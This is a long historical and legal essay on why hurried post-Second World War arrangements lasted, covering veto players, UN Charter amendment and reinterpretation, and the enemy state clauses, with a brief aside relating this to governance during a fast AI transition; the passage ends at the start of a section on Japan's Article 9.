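# Why the hurried arrangements made after the Second World War lasted for decades

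## The hurried arrangements of 1943–1951 and what it means for them to last

Between 1943 and 1951 the states that defeated Germany and Japan redrew borders and wrote rules for much of the world. They founded the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, divided Germany and Korea into military zones, shifted Poland westwards, and gave Japan a new constitution. The period runs from December 1943, when the commission that planned the occupation of Germany first met informally, to the peace treaty with Japan in September 1951. Officials did much of the work in weeks and some of it in days. They described several of the results as stopgaps to hold until a peace conference could meet. Forty years later nearly all of the best-known arrangements still existed in some form, and most still do today.

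The men who made these arrangements mostly planned for continued cooperation among the victors. Instead, from about 1947 to 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals in the Cold War, each leading a bloc of states but never fighting the other directly. The strategic historian Lawrence Freedman, in *The Interplay Between the International System and the Global Nuclear Order*, describes how two alliances, NATO from 1949 and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact from 1955, divided Europe, each under a superpower with a large nuclear arsenal.

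The permanent five are China, France, Russia (until 1991 the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States. They hold permanent seats on the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions or the use of force, and any one of them can veto its decisions.

The victors governed the defeated countries through occupation regimes. Germany had no government of its own. The American, British, French and Soviet commanders-in-chief each ruled a zone, and they met as the Allied Control Council to decide matters that affected the whole country. Those decisions had to be unanimous. In Japan, the American general Douglas MacArthur held supreme authority but left a Japanese cabinet and parliament in place and worked through them.

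### Six arrangements and how long they took

| Arrangement | Time spent on it | In effect from | Did its makers call it provisional? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter | Seven weeks of outline talks in 1944, nine weeks of conference in 1945 | October 1945 | No | In force |
| Germany's occupation zones | Eight months | Summer 1945 | Yes | Gone; the last four-power rights ended with reunification |
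| Oder–Neisse line | Three days for the final text | August 1945 | Yes | The border between Germany and Poland |
| 38th parallel in Korea | One night, or about three weeks | August 1945 | Yes | Replaced in 1953 by a ceasefire line close to it |
| Japan's constitution | Ten days for the American draft, nine months in all | May 1947 | No | In force, never amended |
| Bretton Woods institutions | Three weeks of conference, after about two years of preparation | December 1945 | No | IMF and World Bank still operating |

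Some of these arrangements were more hurried than others, and the UN Charter was among the slower ones. American, British, Soviet and Chinese diplomats drafted an outline at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington, between 21 August and 7 October 1944, according to World History Encyclopedia's *How the United Nations was Born from WWII*. They could not agree on how the Security Council should vote. According to the United Nations' own history, Churchill, Roosevelt and Stalin settled that at Yalta in February 1945 and called a conference at San Francisco for 25 April. Delegates from fifty nations adopted the text there on 25 June and signed it the next day. The United Nations' *The San Francisco Conference* gives 24 October as the date the Charter took effect, once the Council's five permanent members and a majority of the other signatories had ratified it. Nobody presented the Charter as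 a stopgap, and its drafters gave each permanent member a veto over amendments.

The German zones took nearly as long. The European Advisory Commission, a committee of American, British and Soviet diplomats in London, held its first formal meeting on 14 January 1944, according to the minutes listed in the Bundesarchiv's *Dokumente zur Deutschlandpolitik*. Five months into the work, Time's *Foreign News* described the plan as tentative. On 12 September the commission adopted the *Protocol on Zones of Occupation and the Administration of "Greater Berlin"* (1944), which divided Germany into three zones "for the purposes of occupation" and put Berlin under joint rule. The protocol defined the Soviet zone down to the provincial boundaries, but it had a row of asterisks in place of the occupying power's name for each of the two western zones, because Britain and the United States had not agreed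 who would take which. France got a zone only after Yalta. The three governments had therefore settled the boundary between the Soviet zone and the rest first, and that boundary later mattered most.

Poland's new western frontier went through much faster, at least on paper. On 30 July 1945, the American delegation at the Potsdam conference submitted a *Proposal by the United States Delegation* (1945) that put German land east of the Oder and western Neisse rivers under Polish administration. About three days later, the same paragraphs appeared nearly word for word in the signed *Protocol of the Proceedings of the Berlin Conference* (1945). The only change to the line moved its northern end from the port of Swinemünde to just west of it. The three leaders wrote that the final frontier "should await the peace settlement", and that Poland would administer the land "pending" that decision. The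 American president and the British prime minister promised to support the transfer of the Königsberg area to the Soviet Union at the peace settlement, but they gave Poland no such promise about its land.

The 38th parallel is the standard example of haste. Dean Rusk, then a colonel and later US secretary of state, recalled the decision in a 1950 memorandum, which the State Department's historians print alongside the *Draft Memorandum to the Joint Chiefs of Staff* on the occupation of Korea. Japan's surrender had come suddenly. During an all-night meeting, on what Rusk believed was 10–11 August 1945, a senior official sent him and Colonel Charles Bonesteel into the next room to find a line. The State Department wanted American troops to take the surrender as far north as possible, but the army had few troops within reach. They chose the 38th parallel because it left the capital, Seoul, on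 the American side. *How 2 Colonels and a National Geographic Map Divided Korea*, in The National Interest, dates Truman's approval to 14 August and the Soviet Union's agreement to 16 August. The agreement surprised Rusk, who had thought the Soviets might hold out for a line further south.

Rusk stressed in 1950 that he was writing from memory, and in his 1991 memoir, which National Geographic quotes, he put the meeting on 14 August instead. In *The Potsdam Conference and the Role of the U.S. in the Division*, Lee (2013) uses the oral testimony of General John Hull, the US Army's chief of operations, to argue that Hull had drawn a line along the parallel at Potsdam around 25 July. If Lee is right, the colonels drew on an idea that was already circulating, and the choice took weeks. Either way, nobody meant the line as a border. Park (1981) calls it a temporary division for disarming Japanese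 troops. That same August, American officials were already planning to merge the two zones' civil administrations as soon as practicable and then place the whole country under a four-power trusteeship.

On 1 February 1946 the Mainichi Shimbun published a leaked draft of a constitution for Japan, written by a government committee. Two days later MacArthur ordered his own staff to write one, according to the National Diet Library's chronology. The staff split into eight committees, worked in what their chief called absolute secrecy, and produced 92 articles. Their minutes and drafts survive in the library's collection under *GHQ Original Draft*. On 13 February they rejected the government's proposal and handed over their own. Five days later they demanded an answer within 48 hours, and on 22 February the cabinet gave in. The emperor promulgated the finished text on 3 November. Legally, it was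 a revision of the 1889 constitution and had no expiry date.

The Bretton Woods institutions are named after the New Hampshire resort where delegates from 44 countries met in July 1944. The IMF was to supervise a system of fixed exchange rates, in which members pegged their currencies to the dollar and the United States exchanged dollars for gold at a set price. The World Bank was to lend for reconstruction and development. The planners had counted on Soviet membership, and Washington was shocked when Moscow announced in late 1945 that it would stay out, according to *World order*, an Engelsberg Ideas essay on how much of the postwar settlement was improvised.

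### Lock-in, and two things that look like it

Lock-in means that an arrangement stays in place although some parties want to change it, because something blocks or penalises the change. A locked-in arrangement is not necessarily bad. A rule can protect one country and trap its neighbour, and the rule is still locked in as long as the neighbour wants to leave and cannot.

Many arrangements last without the help of vetoes or switching costs. At Potsdam the victors agreed to abolish the Nazi laws, and no later German government tried to bring them back, because hardly anyone with a say in the matter wanted to.

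An arrangement may also last because it works well enough that the parties keep choosing it. This is harder to tell apart from lock-in, as the two Cold War alliances show. The Warsaw Pact was a clear case of lock-in. In Freedman's account, most of its members would not have chosen so close a tie to Moscow, and force brought Hungary back into line in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. NATO is harder to classify. Most of its members privately doubted that the United States would risk its own cities for them, but they concluded that relying on the American guarantee was safer and cheaper than the alternatives. They may have been satisfied with the alliance, or they may have stayed because leaving was too difficult. The test is whether a government would still stay if it could change course without loss. If it would, it is content with what it has, and if not, it is in a mild form of lock-in. Historians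 can rarely test this directly, though they can sometimes find a cabinet paper in which ministers considered the same question.

### Who wanted change, what they tried, what stopped them

To show that an arrangement lasted through lock-in, one has to identify who wanted it changed, what they did about it, and what defeated them. If nobody wanted it changed, there was no lock-in. Without evidence of what defeated the people who did, one has shown only that they were unhappy with the rule and that it did not change.

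Churchill challenged the German zones before they had come into operation. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, Western armies stood well inside the area promised to the Soviet Union. Through May and June, Churchill argued for keeping them there as a bargaining counter for the coming conference. Truman insisted on carrying out the zones agreement, and the American troops withdrew. This comes from a memorandum by Mosely (1945), *Maisky Proposal for Internationalizing the Ruhr*. Mosely was an American adviser to the commission that had drawn the zones, so he had some stake in thinking, as he did, that Truman was right. By his account, Churchill could not hold the line without American troops, and Truman, who commanded them, would not break the agreement.

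Japan's constitution has never been amended, but Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants a proposal for the first amendment "in sight" by early 2027. Her Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and its ally, the Japan Innovation Party, won more than two-thirds of the lower house in February 2026. However, an amendment needs two-thirds of both houses and then a referendum, and the coalition lacks even a simple majority in the upper house, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Constitution at Critical Juncture 80 Years On* (2026). The coalition parties also disagree about Article 9, under which Japan renounces war and the possession of armed forces. According to Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026), the LDP would keep the present wording and add an article on the existing Self-Defense Forces, while the Japan Innovation Party would delete the ban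 on forces and write in a national defence force. Relaxing the two-thirds rule would not settle that disagreement. The obstacles of 2026 also do not necessarily explain why the constitution went unamended in 1956 or 1996, when other people wanted other changes.

The method may miss the strongest obstacles, because people who are sure of losing often don't try, which leaves few failed attempts to study. A lack of attempts can mean that people were content or that they had given up. Telling which requires private evidence, such as memoranda, diaries, and proposals that were drafted but never submitted.

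### Counting the arrangements that ended

The six cases above are famous partly because they lasted, which makes them a poor sample from which to learn why things last. Other arrangements of the same kind, most of them from the same few years, had much shorter lives:

- the Allied Control Council in Germany, 1945–1948
- the Free Territory of Trieste, 1947–1954
- the four-power occupation of Austria, 1945–1955
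- the 17th parallel in Vietnam, 1954–1975
- the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates, 1945–1973

Great powers drew a simple line across Korea at the 38th parallel and then armed both sides of it. This does not by itself explain why the division lasted, because much the same happened at the 17th parallel in Vietnam, where the division did not last. Haste does not explain why some arrangements lasted either, since those that did not last were also made in a hurry.

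One way round the problem is to follow every clause of a single document. The Potsdam protocol suits this well, because three governments agreed its dozens of clauses in about two and a half weeks. How long a clause survived did not depend on how permanent the drafters made it sound. They decided to treat Germany as a single economic unit, but by 1948 it had two currencies. They declared that the zone of Tangier in Morocco should remain international, and it did until 1956. They ordered that Germany's armed forces be "completely and finally abolished" to prevent militarism from ever reviving, but West Germany had an army again in 1955. They left the Polish frontier "pending", and it has now stood for 81 years.

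The count also depends on what one treats as a single arrangement. Fixed exchange rates ended, but the IMF continued. The Control Council stopped working, while the zones beneath it became two states. The Engelsberg Ideas essay argues that the postwar order kept changing, and that the IMF, founded for Keynesian purposes, ended up promoting free-market globalisation. This is a fair warning against assuming that an institution is unchanged because its name is. The argument is weaker for borders, because anyone can check whether a line on the ground has moved.

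### Why people who study AI look to 1945

A fast AI transition is a period in which artificial intelligence brings decades of technical and economic change in a few years. Governments and companies would have months, rather than the usual decades, to decide who controls the most powerful systems and on what terms.

People who study whether hurried agreements on AI could last look to the late 1940s because negotiators then worked under similar pressure and with power very unevenly spread. According to the Engelsberg Ideas essay, the United States made 60 per cent of the industrial world's output in 1945 and had the only nuclear weapons, but its share of world GDP fell from about half in 1950 to around a quarter by 1980. Several of the terms it had helped to write outlasted that advantage. If hurried terms tend to last, the first draft of any AI agreement matters a great deal, even if negotiators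 call it temporary, but if the postwar arrangements that lasted are exceptions, there is more room to correct early mistakes.

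## Amendment rules that give the winners a veto

An arrangement can outlast the conditions that produced it because the people who wrote it also wrote the rule for changing it. The UN Charter is the clearest postwar example. Its amendment rules are in Chapter XVIII, which consists of two short articles. Article 108 covers single amendments, and Article 109 covers a conference of all members to review the whole text.

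| Step | Single amendment (Article 108) | Review conference (Article 109) | Can one permanent member block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a conference | Not needed | Two-thirds of the General Assembly (129 of 193 states) and any nine of the Security Council's 15 members | No |
| Adopting the text | Two-thirds of the Assembly (129) | Two-thirds of the conference | No |
| Ratifying it | Two-thirds of all members (129), including all of the permanent five | The same | Yes |

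Any member state can propose an amendment in the General Assembly, where each state has one vote. Article 108 requires the votes of two-thirds of all members, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no. States then ratify the amendment through their own constitutional processes, which in the United States requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Charter sets no deadline for ratification. Once the required states have ratified, the amendment binds every member, including those that opposed it. A permanent member that is outvoted in the General Assembly can still block an amendment by not ratifying it.

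### What the smaller states got in return

Most delegations at San Francisco resented the great powers' special position, according to Finkelstein (1955), in *Reviewing the United Nations Charter*. They accepted that some veto was necessary but thought this one too broad. The veto over amendments made this worse, because they could not correct the first veto later. Some wanted a right to withdraw instead. In the American delegation's minutes, published by the US State Department, Nelson Rockefeller remarked that Ecuador had changed its mind about such a right because the major powers insisted on keeping their veto over amendments. The final Charter has no withdrawal clause.

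The smaller states did get Article 109(3), which automatically put the question of a review conference on the Assembly's agenda if none had met by its tenth annual session, in 1955. A simple majority of the Assembly and any seven of the eleven members the Council then had could call the conference. John Foster Dulles, an American delegate, later acknowledged that the Charter would not have won acceptance without this provision. Justin Haner, who quotes him in Foreign Policy In Focus, goes further and argues that delegates accepted the Charter's faults only temporarily, on condition that a conference would be held within ten years.

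Article 109(3) guaranteed only a vote on whether to hold a conference, at a lower threshold than usual, and left the ratification rule unchanged. Time's *international from where to where* predicted in 1945 that amendment would be just as difficult in 1955 if the big powers were still as big and in the same state of mind. A few lawyers looked for a loophole. Finkelstein's notes record that Jacob Robinson asked whether the ratification rule, in paragraph 2, clearly applied to a conference called under paragraph 3. Dulles, by then secretary of state, told a Senate subcommittee in 1954 that it did.

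### The conference that would meet "at an appropriate time"

Technical preparations for 1955 were thorough. According to the United Nations, its lawyers compiled the *Repertory of Practice*, five volumes on how each organ had applied the Charter, mainly to help the Assembly decide about the conference. The political basis for the conference was much weaker. The United States mainly wanted to stop the veto from applying to the admission of new members, and the Soviet Union rejected this outright.

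The records of the UN General Assembly (1955) show that seven states, including the United Kingdom and the United States, sponsored the proposal to hold a conference. Carlos Romulo of the Philippines supported it and said that if the UN could not stand honest self-examination, it was living on borrowed time. Bolivia's delegate did not object to a conference but thought a review would be possible only after the Cold War had given way to peaceful coexistence. He also credited the veto with keeping the great powers from walking out.

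In November 1955 the General Assembly decided that a conference to review the UN Charter "shall be held at an appropriate time", and the Security Council agreed the next month although the Soviet Union voted against, according to Ryan (2026), in *Reviewing the UN Charter*. A committee of all the members was to find the time and place. It reported back repeatedly, and each time the Assembly voted that the moment had not come, according to Bellion-Jourdan (2026), in *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review*. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference* (1967) covers a two-day meeting in September 1967 at which Kurt Waldheim, later UN secretary-general, proposed keeping the committee but convening it only on request. The Soviet delegate saw no justification for a review. Nobody voted against Waldheim's draft, and the committee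 soon stopped meeting.

Permanent members could not veto the conference itself, but their veto over amendments probably did much to prevent it. Governments knew that any amendment would need ratification by all five, as Panama's delegate reminded the Assembly in 1955, and few want to spend years negotiating a text that one of the five will refuse. But delegates also cited the Cold War climate and a fear that a quarrelsome conference might break up the organisation, and the public record does not show which motive mattered most.

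### The arithmetic of five vetoes

A veto player is a party whose agreement is required before an arrangement can be changed. The political scientist George Tsebelis gave the theory of veto players its usual form in the 1990s. A change passes only if every veto player prefers it to the existing arrangement, so adding a player can shrink the set of changes that can pass but never enlarge it. The distance between the players' positions matters as much as their number. If two players want to move a rule in opposite directions, each blocks the change the other wants, and the rule stays as it is. Adding a third player whose position lies between theirs makes no difference, because the first two already block every change.

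If each of the five has a 70 per cent chance of ratifying a given change, and each decides independently, the chance that all five ratify is about 17 per cent. If ratification by any three were enough, the chance would be about 84 per cent. For an even chance under the unanimity rule, each member would have to be about 87 per cent likely to ratify.

The assumption that the five decide independently is doubtful. During the Cold War the United States, Britain and France often acted together. If the five formed two camps that each always decided together, the figure would rise to 49 per cent, and if all five always decided alike it would be 70 per cent. It could also fall to zero, if each proposal were opposed by at least one of them, though not always the same one. A government that might refuse alongside others may not want to refuse alone. Sponsors also shape their proposals around what they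 think the five will accept.

Treating refusals as chance also fails to explain why the veto has lasted. If each attempt had an independent 17 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would give about an 84 per cent chance of at least one success. Chance refusals would therefore delay change but not prevent it for 80 years. The veto could have survived unchanged only if at least one permanent member had a steady interest in keeping it.

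### The amendments that passed

Members have amended the Charter in three rounds, which the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* lists:

- In 1965 the Security Council grew from 11 to 15 members, and the Economic and Social Council from 18 to 27.
- In 1968 the number of Council votes needed to call a review conference rose from seven to nine, to match the larger Council.
- In 1973 the Economic and Social Council doubled to 54.

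There have been none since.

The first round is the best test, because the permanent members did not want it. Latin American states and Spain proposed a larger Council in 1956, but the Soviet Union delayed the proposal for years, partly by tying it to the dispute over which government should represent China. When the Assembly voted on 17 December 1963, Ryan reports, France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the United Kingdom and the United States abstained. China, whose seat the government in Taiwan then held, was the only permanent member to vote in favour. Yet all five ratified the amendments, which took effect on 31 August 1965.

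Ryan suggests that decolonisation changed the great powers' calculation. Dozens of new African and Asian states had joined, and a government that refused them seats would have lost goodwill. This is plausible and fits the timing, but confirming it would require cabinet papers.

The change was also easier for the five permanent members to accept because they lost little power by it. Before 1965 a resolution needed seven votes out of eleven, so the five, if united, had to win over two elected members. Since then they have needed four. This made it somewhat harder for them to pass a resolution, but each could still block one as easily as before. The other two rounds of amendments did not touch the veto either. Permanent members have been willing to ratify changes they disliked when they stood to lose little and many states were asking. They did not give up any part of the veto in any of the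 three rounds, so we cannot tell from these cases what would persuade them to.

### One veto instead of five

Members of the IMF vote in proportion to their quotas, the sums they pay in, which roughly follow the size of their economies. An amendment to the IMF's Articles of Agreement needs the approval of three-fifths of the members, together holding 85 per cent of the votes. The United States has about 16.5 per cent, so it is the only country that can block any amendment by itself, though several others can do so together. A few provisions, such as the right to withdraw, can be amended only with every member's consent.

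A veto that depends on a share of the votes can be lost if the share falls. Amendments to the IMF's Articles originally needed 80 per cent of the votes, and the United States held around 30 per cent. By the 1970s its share was slipping towards 20 per cent, the point at which it would have lost its veto, and the amendment of 1978 raised the threshold to 85 per cent. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have never needed such a change because the Charter lists them by name, so Britain and France kept their vetoes while their relative power declined.

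If Washington is the only veto holder and has a 70 per cent chance of agreeing to a change, the change passes 70 per cent of the time, provided enough other members agree. With five veto holders, each equally likely to agree, the figure would be 17 per cent. The IMF has amended its Articles seven times, most recently in 2016, which fits the theory, although two institutions are a small sample and much of the IMF's business is technical. The 2016 change also resembles the Council enlargement of 1965. The IMF's governors approved it in December 2010, in a package that moved about six per cent of quotas towards emerging economies and other under-represented countries. The US Congress took five years to accept it, and the United States still had more than 15 per cent of the votes afterwards, enough to block further amendments.

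### Do the reformers block themselves?

Council reform may fail because the states that want it disagree about what it should be, which has little to do with vetoes. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, known as the Group of Four or G4, each seek a permanent seat. Uniting for Consensus, a group led by Italy that includes Pakistan, wants only more elected seats. The African Union wants permanent seats for Africa, with the veto. These states have been negotiating at the UN since 2009 and have not even agreed on a text to bargain from.

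The numbers support this objection. In July 2026 the G4 told the Assembly that 119 states had spoken for expanding both the permanent and the elected seats, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026), a transcript of the debate. The G4 compared this with a simple majority of 97. But an amendment needs 129, so by the G4's own count the proposal is ten votes short before any permanent member has to decide whether to ratify. Support for the principle may also shrink once a text names the countries that get the seats. The 1963 enlargement was easier to unite behind because it added only elected seats, which any state could hope to win.

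The permanent members also play a part in the talks on Security Council reform. In October 2026 China's ambassador opposed setting any deadline or moving early to negotiations on a text, according to Global Times' *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026). Russia favours seats for African and Asian states but no more for the West, according to Sevriuk and Kostina's *Масса вето* (2026) in Izvestia. That would exclude Germany. As long as the talks produce no text, a permanent member can support reform in general without having to reject a particular amendment.

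The amendment rule probably also worsens the dispute among reformers. A new permanent member with the same powers as the present five could block its own removal. Italy and Pakistan therefore have more reason to resist a German or Indian seat than they would if a later Assembly could take it away. India insists that any new permanent members must have the veto. If six states joined on those terms, eleven states could veto the next amendment, and the 17 per cent in the example above would fall to 2 per cent.

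Disagreement among the reformers, then, is the first obstacle to enlarging the Council. But even if all the other 188 states agreed on a text to weaken the veto, it would fail if one of the five permanent members declined to ratify it.

### Reform talks and the Article 109 campaign in late 2026

On 28 July 2026 the Assembly decided without a vote to carry the Council talks over to its next session, as it has done every year since they began. India's delegate said the talks had gone through 17 cycles with "no liberation in sight". The co-chairs have suggested a compromise in which seats would belong to regions instead of named countries. China likes the idea, but the G4 and India reject it as a poor substitute for permanent seats. Pakistan wants positions to converge before anyone negotiates on a text, and Russia warned against "presenting the desirable as possible", according to the United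 Nations' *Adopting Several Drafts, General Assembly Decides to Immediately Continue Negotiations*.

In October India complained that opponents were using the demand for consensus as a "disguised, de facto veto", although the 2008 decision that set up the talks on Security Council reform asks only for the widest possible political acceptance (IANS, *India decries 'disguised, de facto veto' preventing UNSC reform advancing*, 2026). If India is right, states without a permanent seat are using the talks to exercise a veto that the Charter does not give them. The General Assembly's new president, Khalilur Rahman, intends to lead the process himself (IANS, *UNGA president 'intends to lead' UNSC reform process*, 2026), and Izvestia expected further meetings in December.

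Other campaigners are again seeking a review conference. The Article 109 Coalition, a network of civil society groups, grew out of a meeting in Nairobi in 2024 and formally launched the next year. The leaders of Brazil, India and South Africa called for a conference in November 2024. Kazakhstan and The Gambia endorsed the idea in 2025, Haner writes, and Romania called for a conference in 2026. In September 2026 Takaichi, the Japanese prime minister, told the Assembly that the Charter should be reviewed. This support is still far short of the 129 votes needed to call a conference, and none has been scheduled.

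In CIVICUS Lens' *GLOBAL GOVERNANCE* (2026), an interview, the coalition's director, Heba Aly, calls a conference "very much within reach" because the permanent five cannot veto it. She is right that they cannot veto the conference, but any one of them can still block a Charter change by refusing to ratify it. Some governments fear that a conference could weaken the UN's commitments on human rights and gender equality. Aly answers that attempts to roll back such norms in the Assembly have fallen short of the two-thirds majority that a Charter change requires. The ratification rule also protects those commitments, since any one of the five could reject a Charter that weakened them.

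Ryan concedes that no procedure avoids the ratification rule, and he bases his case for a conference on what it could do without amendments. For example, governments could agree on how to apply Article 27(3), which requires a Council member that is party to a dispute to abstain from certain votes on it. Members rarely follow that rule today. An agreed reading would need no ratification, although a permanent member could still ignore it.

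## Changing what a charter means without changing its text

Since 1946 governments have repeatedly changed how the UN Charter works by agreeing to read it differently, which requires no ratification. When such a change lasts, lawyers call it an informal amendment, meaning that a legal text is applied in a new way although its words stay the same. Passchier's thesis *Informal constitutional change* (2017) shows that national constitutions change this way too. Its chapter *Comparative observations* compares Japan with Germany, where European Union law altered the meaning of several constitutional provisions, and with the United States, where presidents acquired broad power to use force without any change to the constitution's clauses on war.

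In ordinary interpretation, officials choose between meanings the words can already have. In an informal amendment, they apply the text in a way that its first readers would have rejected, and the other parties come to treat this as the rule. In a breach, one party departs from the text and the others keep objecting. If the objections stop, a breach can become an informal amendment. Governments making an informal amendment nearly always call it interpretation, and treaty law gives them a reason to. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to consider later practice that shows the parties' agreement on a meaning, but the governments that negotiated it dropped a draft article that would have let practice modify a treaty.

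### Abstaining without vetoing

Under Article 27(3), a Security Council decision on a matter of substance needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Taken literally, this wording means that a resolution fails if a permanent member abstains. But in April 1946 the Council treated a resolution about Franco's Spain as passed although the Soviet Union had abstained, and it has interpreted the rule that way ever since.

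South Africa challenged the practice after the Council asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, about the legal consequences of South Africa's refusal to leave Namibia. It argued that the request was invalid because two permanent members had abstained on it. The Court's *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971* (1971) rejected the argument. The judges found that Council presidents and members had "consistently and uniformly" treated a voluntary abstention as no bar to a resolution, and that UN members had generally accepted this. They also noted that the practice continued unchanged after Article 27 was amended in 1965. This is strong evidence of consent, since governments had changed the number of votes the article required but left its words about concurring votes alone.

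South Africa also relied on the rule that a party to a dispute must abstain. The judges replied that the Council had listed Namibia as a "situation" and had never determined that a "dispute" existed, so the rule did not apply. The Council can therefore avoid the rule by labelling a matter a "situation", which helps to explain why members rarely follow it.

The abstention practice suits all five permanent members because each can show disapproval of a resolution without being blamed for blocking it, and can still use the veto. By August 2026 Russia and the Soviet Union had vetoed 162 resolutions and the United States 95, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?*, while Britain and France have not used the veto since 1989. The practice also lets the elected members pass a resolution without a yes vote from any permanent member. In December 1973 the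 ten of them did this with a resolution on a Middle East peace conference, when four permanent members abstained and China took no part.

### Acting through the General Assembly

In June 1950 the Soviet Union was boycotting the Security Council because Taiwan's government held China's seat. The Council voted without it to help South Korea against the North's invasion. The Soviet government called the resolutions illegal, and in August its delegate returned and could veto any further ones. So the United States turned to the General Assembly, where it could count on a large majority.

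The Assembly adopted the *Uniting for Peace* resolution on 3 November 1950. It allows the Assembly to recommend collective measures, including armed force against an aggressor, when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from dealing with a threat to peace. Seven Council members (now nine) or a majority of the Assembly can call an emergency session, and no veto applies. The Soviet Union objected that Article 11(2) requires the Assembly to refer any question needing "action" to the Council. Supporters answered that the Charter gives the Council only "primary" responsibility for peace, which leaves room for the Assembly to have a secondary one. The Charter's wording allows either reading, but in practice a veto no longer stopped the UN from calling for force, although the Assembly can only recommend it and states may ignore the recommendation.

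Peacekeeping grew out of this procedure. When Britain and France attacked Egypt in 1956 and vetoed a ceasefire resolution, the Council called an emergency session of the Assembly. The Assembly sent a UN force, with Egypt's consent, to stand between the armies. The Charter provides for peaceful mediation and military enforcement, but it never mentions peacekeeping, which is neither. The Soviet Union refused to pay for the force in Egypt or for the one the Council sent to the Congo in 1960, and France refused to pay for the Congo force.

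The Assembly asked the International Court whether members had to pay. In its 1962 opinion on *Certain Expenses of the United Nations*, the Court held by nine votes to five that the costs were expenses of the organisation, which the Assembly could divide among the members. The majority read the "action" reserved to the Council as coercive action, which did not include a force operating with the host's consent. It also presumed that a UN body acts within its powers when it pursues one of the UN's stated purposes.

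The Soviet Union and France still did not pay. Under Article 19, a member that falls two years behind loses its vote in the Assembly, but in 1964 the Assembly went most of a session without formal votes to avoid applying the rule. The United States stopped trying to enforce it in August 1965. Since then the Council, where the veto applies, has authorised nearly every new peacekeeping force. Peacekeeping kept its legal basis, but the Assembly lost most of its control over when to use it.

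### China's seat and Russia's seat

Article 23 still lists "the Republic of China" and "the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics" as permanent members. The first has been the official name of the government in Taiwan since 1949, and the Soviet Union no longer exists.

Admitting or expelling a member requires a recommendation from the Council, which a permanent member can veto. In October 1971 the Assembly avoided this step by treating China as an existing member and deciding only which government represented it. The United States moved to declare the matter an "important question", which would have required a two-thirds majority of those voting, but lost by 59 to 55. The Assembly then voted by 76 to 35, more than two-thirds anyway, to seat the People's Republic and remove Taiwan's representatives. Choosing between rival governments is ordinary UN business, so this was arguably interpretation,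 but it also transferred a veto from one government to another, although both Taiwan and the United States opposed it.

Russia took over the Soviet Union's Council seat without a vote. On 24 December 1991, as the Soviet Union broke up, President Boris Yeltsin informed the UN secretary-general that Russia was continuing Soviet membership, including the Council seat, with the support of the other former republics in the new Commonwealth of Independent States. No member formally objected. When Serbia and Montenegro made a similar claim to Yugoslavia's membership the next year, the Council and the Assembly refused it, and the country joined as a new member in 2000. The two cases differed legally, but the deciding factor was probably that other states accepted Russia's claim. Nobody wanted to reopen the list of permanent members or leave a nuclear power outside. Ukraine has disputed Russia's right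 to the seat since 2022, without effect.

### The enemy state clauses

Three articles of the Charter refer to "enemy states", meaning the countries that had fought its signatories in the Second World War. Article 107 preserves action that the responsible governments took or authorised against them as a result of that war. Article 53 allows certain measures against renewed aggression by such a state without Security Council authorisation. Article 77 allows territory taken from them to become a UN trusteeship. Japan, Germany and Italy have long been members of the UN, and the clauses still apply to them on paper.

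In February 1995 delegates considered a United Nations draft that called the clauses "obsolete and not applicable". A revision a few weeks later used only the word "obsolete" and proposed deleting the clauses "with prospective effect", which would leave past actions under them undisturbed. The General Assembly kept the weaker wording in resolution 50/52, which it adopted that December by 155 votes to none, with China in favour. It announced that it intended to begin the formal amendment procedure. In 2005 a summit of world leaders resolved by consensus to delete the references, but governments have still not put an amendment to the vote.

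China began citing the clauses again in November 2025. Jiji Press' *Motegi Slams China Diplomat’s Criticism of Takaichi* (2025) reports that Prime Minister Takaichi had told parliament that Japan could use force to defend others in a conflict over Taiwan. On 21 November the Chinese embassy in Tokyo posted that the clauses let the wartime victors take military measures, without Security Council authorisation, against a former Axis power that returned to aggressive policies, according to CGTN's *Chinese embassy in Japan cites UN Enemy State Clauses in X post* (2025). Kyodo News' *China’s UN enemy-clause claim ‘unacceptable’* reports that Japan's chief cabinet secretary called this "contrary to the facts".

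Russia joined the dispute in 2026. In May its delegate raised Article 107 in the Security Council, and Japan's ambassador replied by citing the resolutions of 1995 and 2005 (Yamazaki, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador YAMAZAKI Kazuyuki*, 2026). In August, after Takaichi protested against President Putin's visit to one of the disputed Kuril Islands, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov advised Japan to read Article 107. China's foreign ministry endorsed his remarks and spoke of the clauses' "binding force" (Xinhua, *China agrees with Russian foreign minister's remarks on Japan*, 2026). In September Takaichi asked the Assembly to delete the clauses. Six days later China's envoy answered that they must not be altered or deleted (Xinhua, *UN Charter "enemy state clauses" should stay*, 2026).

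Two permanent members have invoked the clauses as valid law and as a warning, but neither has announced any action under them. The legal case for such action would be weak. Article 107 concerns the consequences of a war that ended in 1945, and the exemption in Article 53 belongs to a rule about regional security arrangements, so neither applies easily to a new war over Taiwan. China has a stronger case that the clauses remain in the text. Huang (2026), in *Reaffirming the "Enemy State Clauses" is essential*, argues that Japan accepted the whole Charter when it joined, and the Assembly cannot delete an article by calling it obsolete.

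Council members rely on the abstention rule year after year, so any government that abandoned it would lose something and would cast doubt on hundreds of past resolutions. The enemy state clauses, by contrast, stayed obsolete without anyone having to do anything, so China could revive them in a social media post while risking almost nothing. The states that had declared the clauses dead in 1995 had no way to hold China to its vote.

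### How Japan acquired armed forces under Article 9

Takaichi's statement about Taiwan depended on an informal amendment to Article 9 of Japan's constitution, which rules out war, armed forces and any "other war potential". Panton (2010) cites a description of the article as having since been continuously reinterpreted in line with the political objectives of the day.

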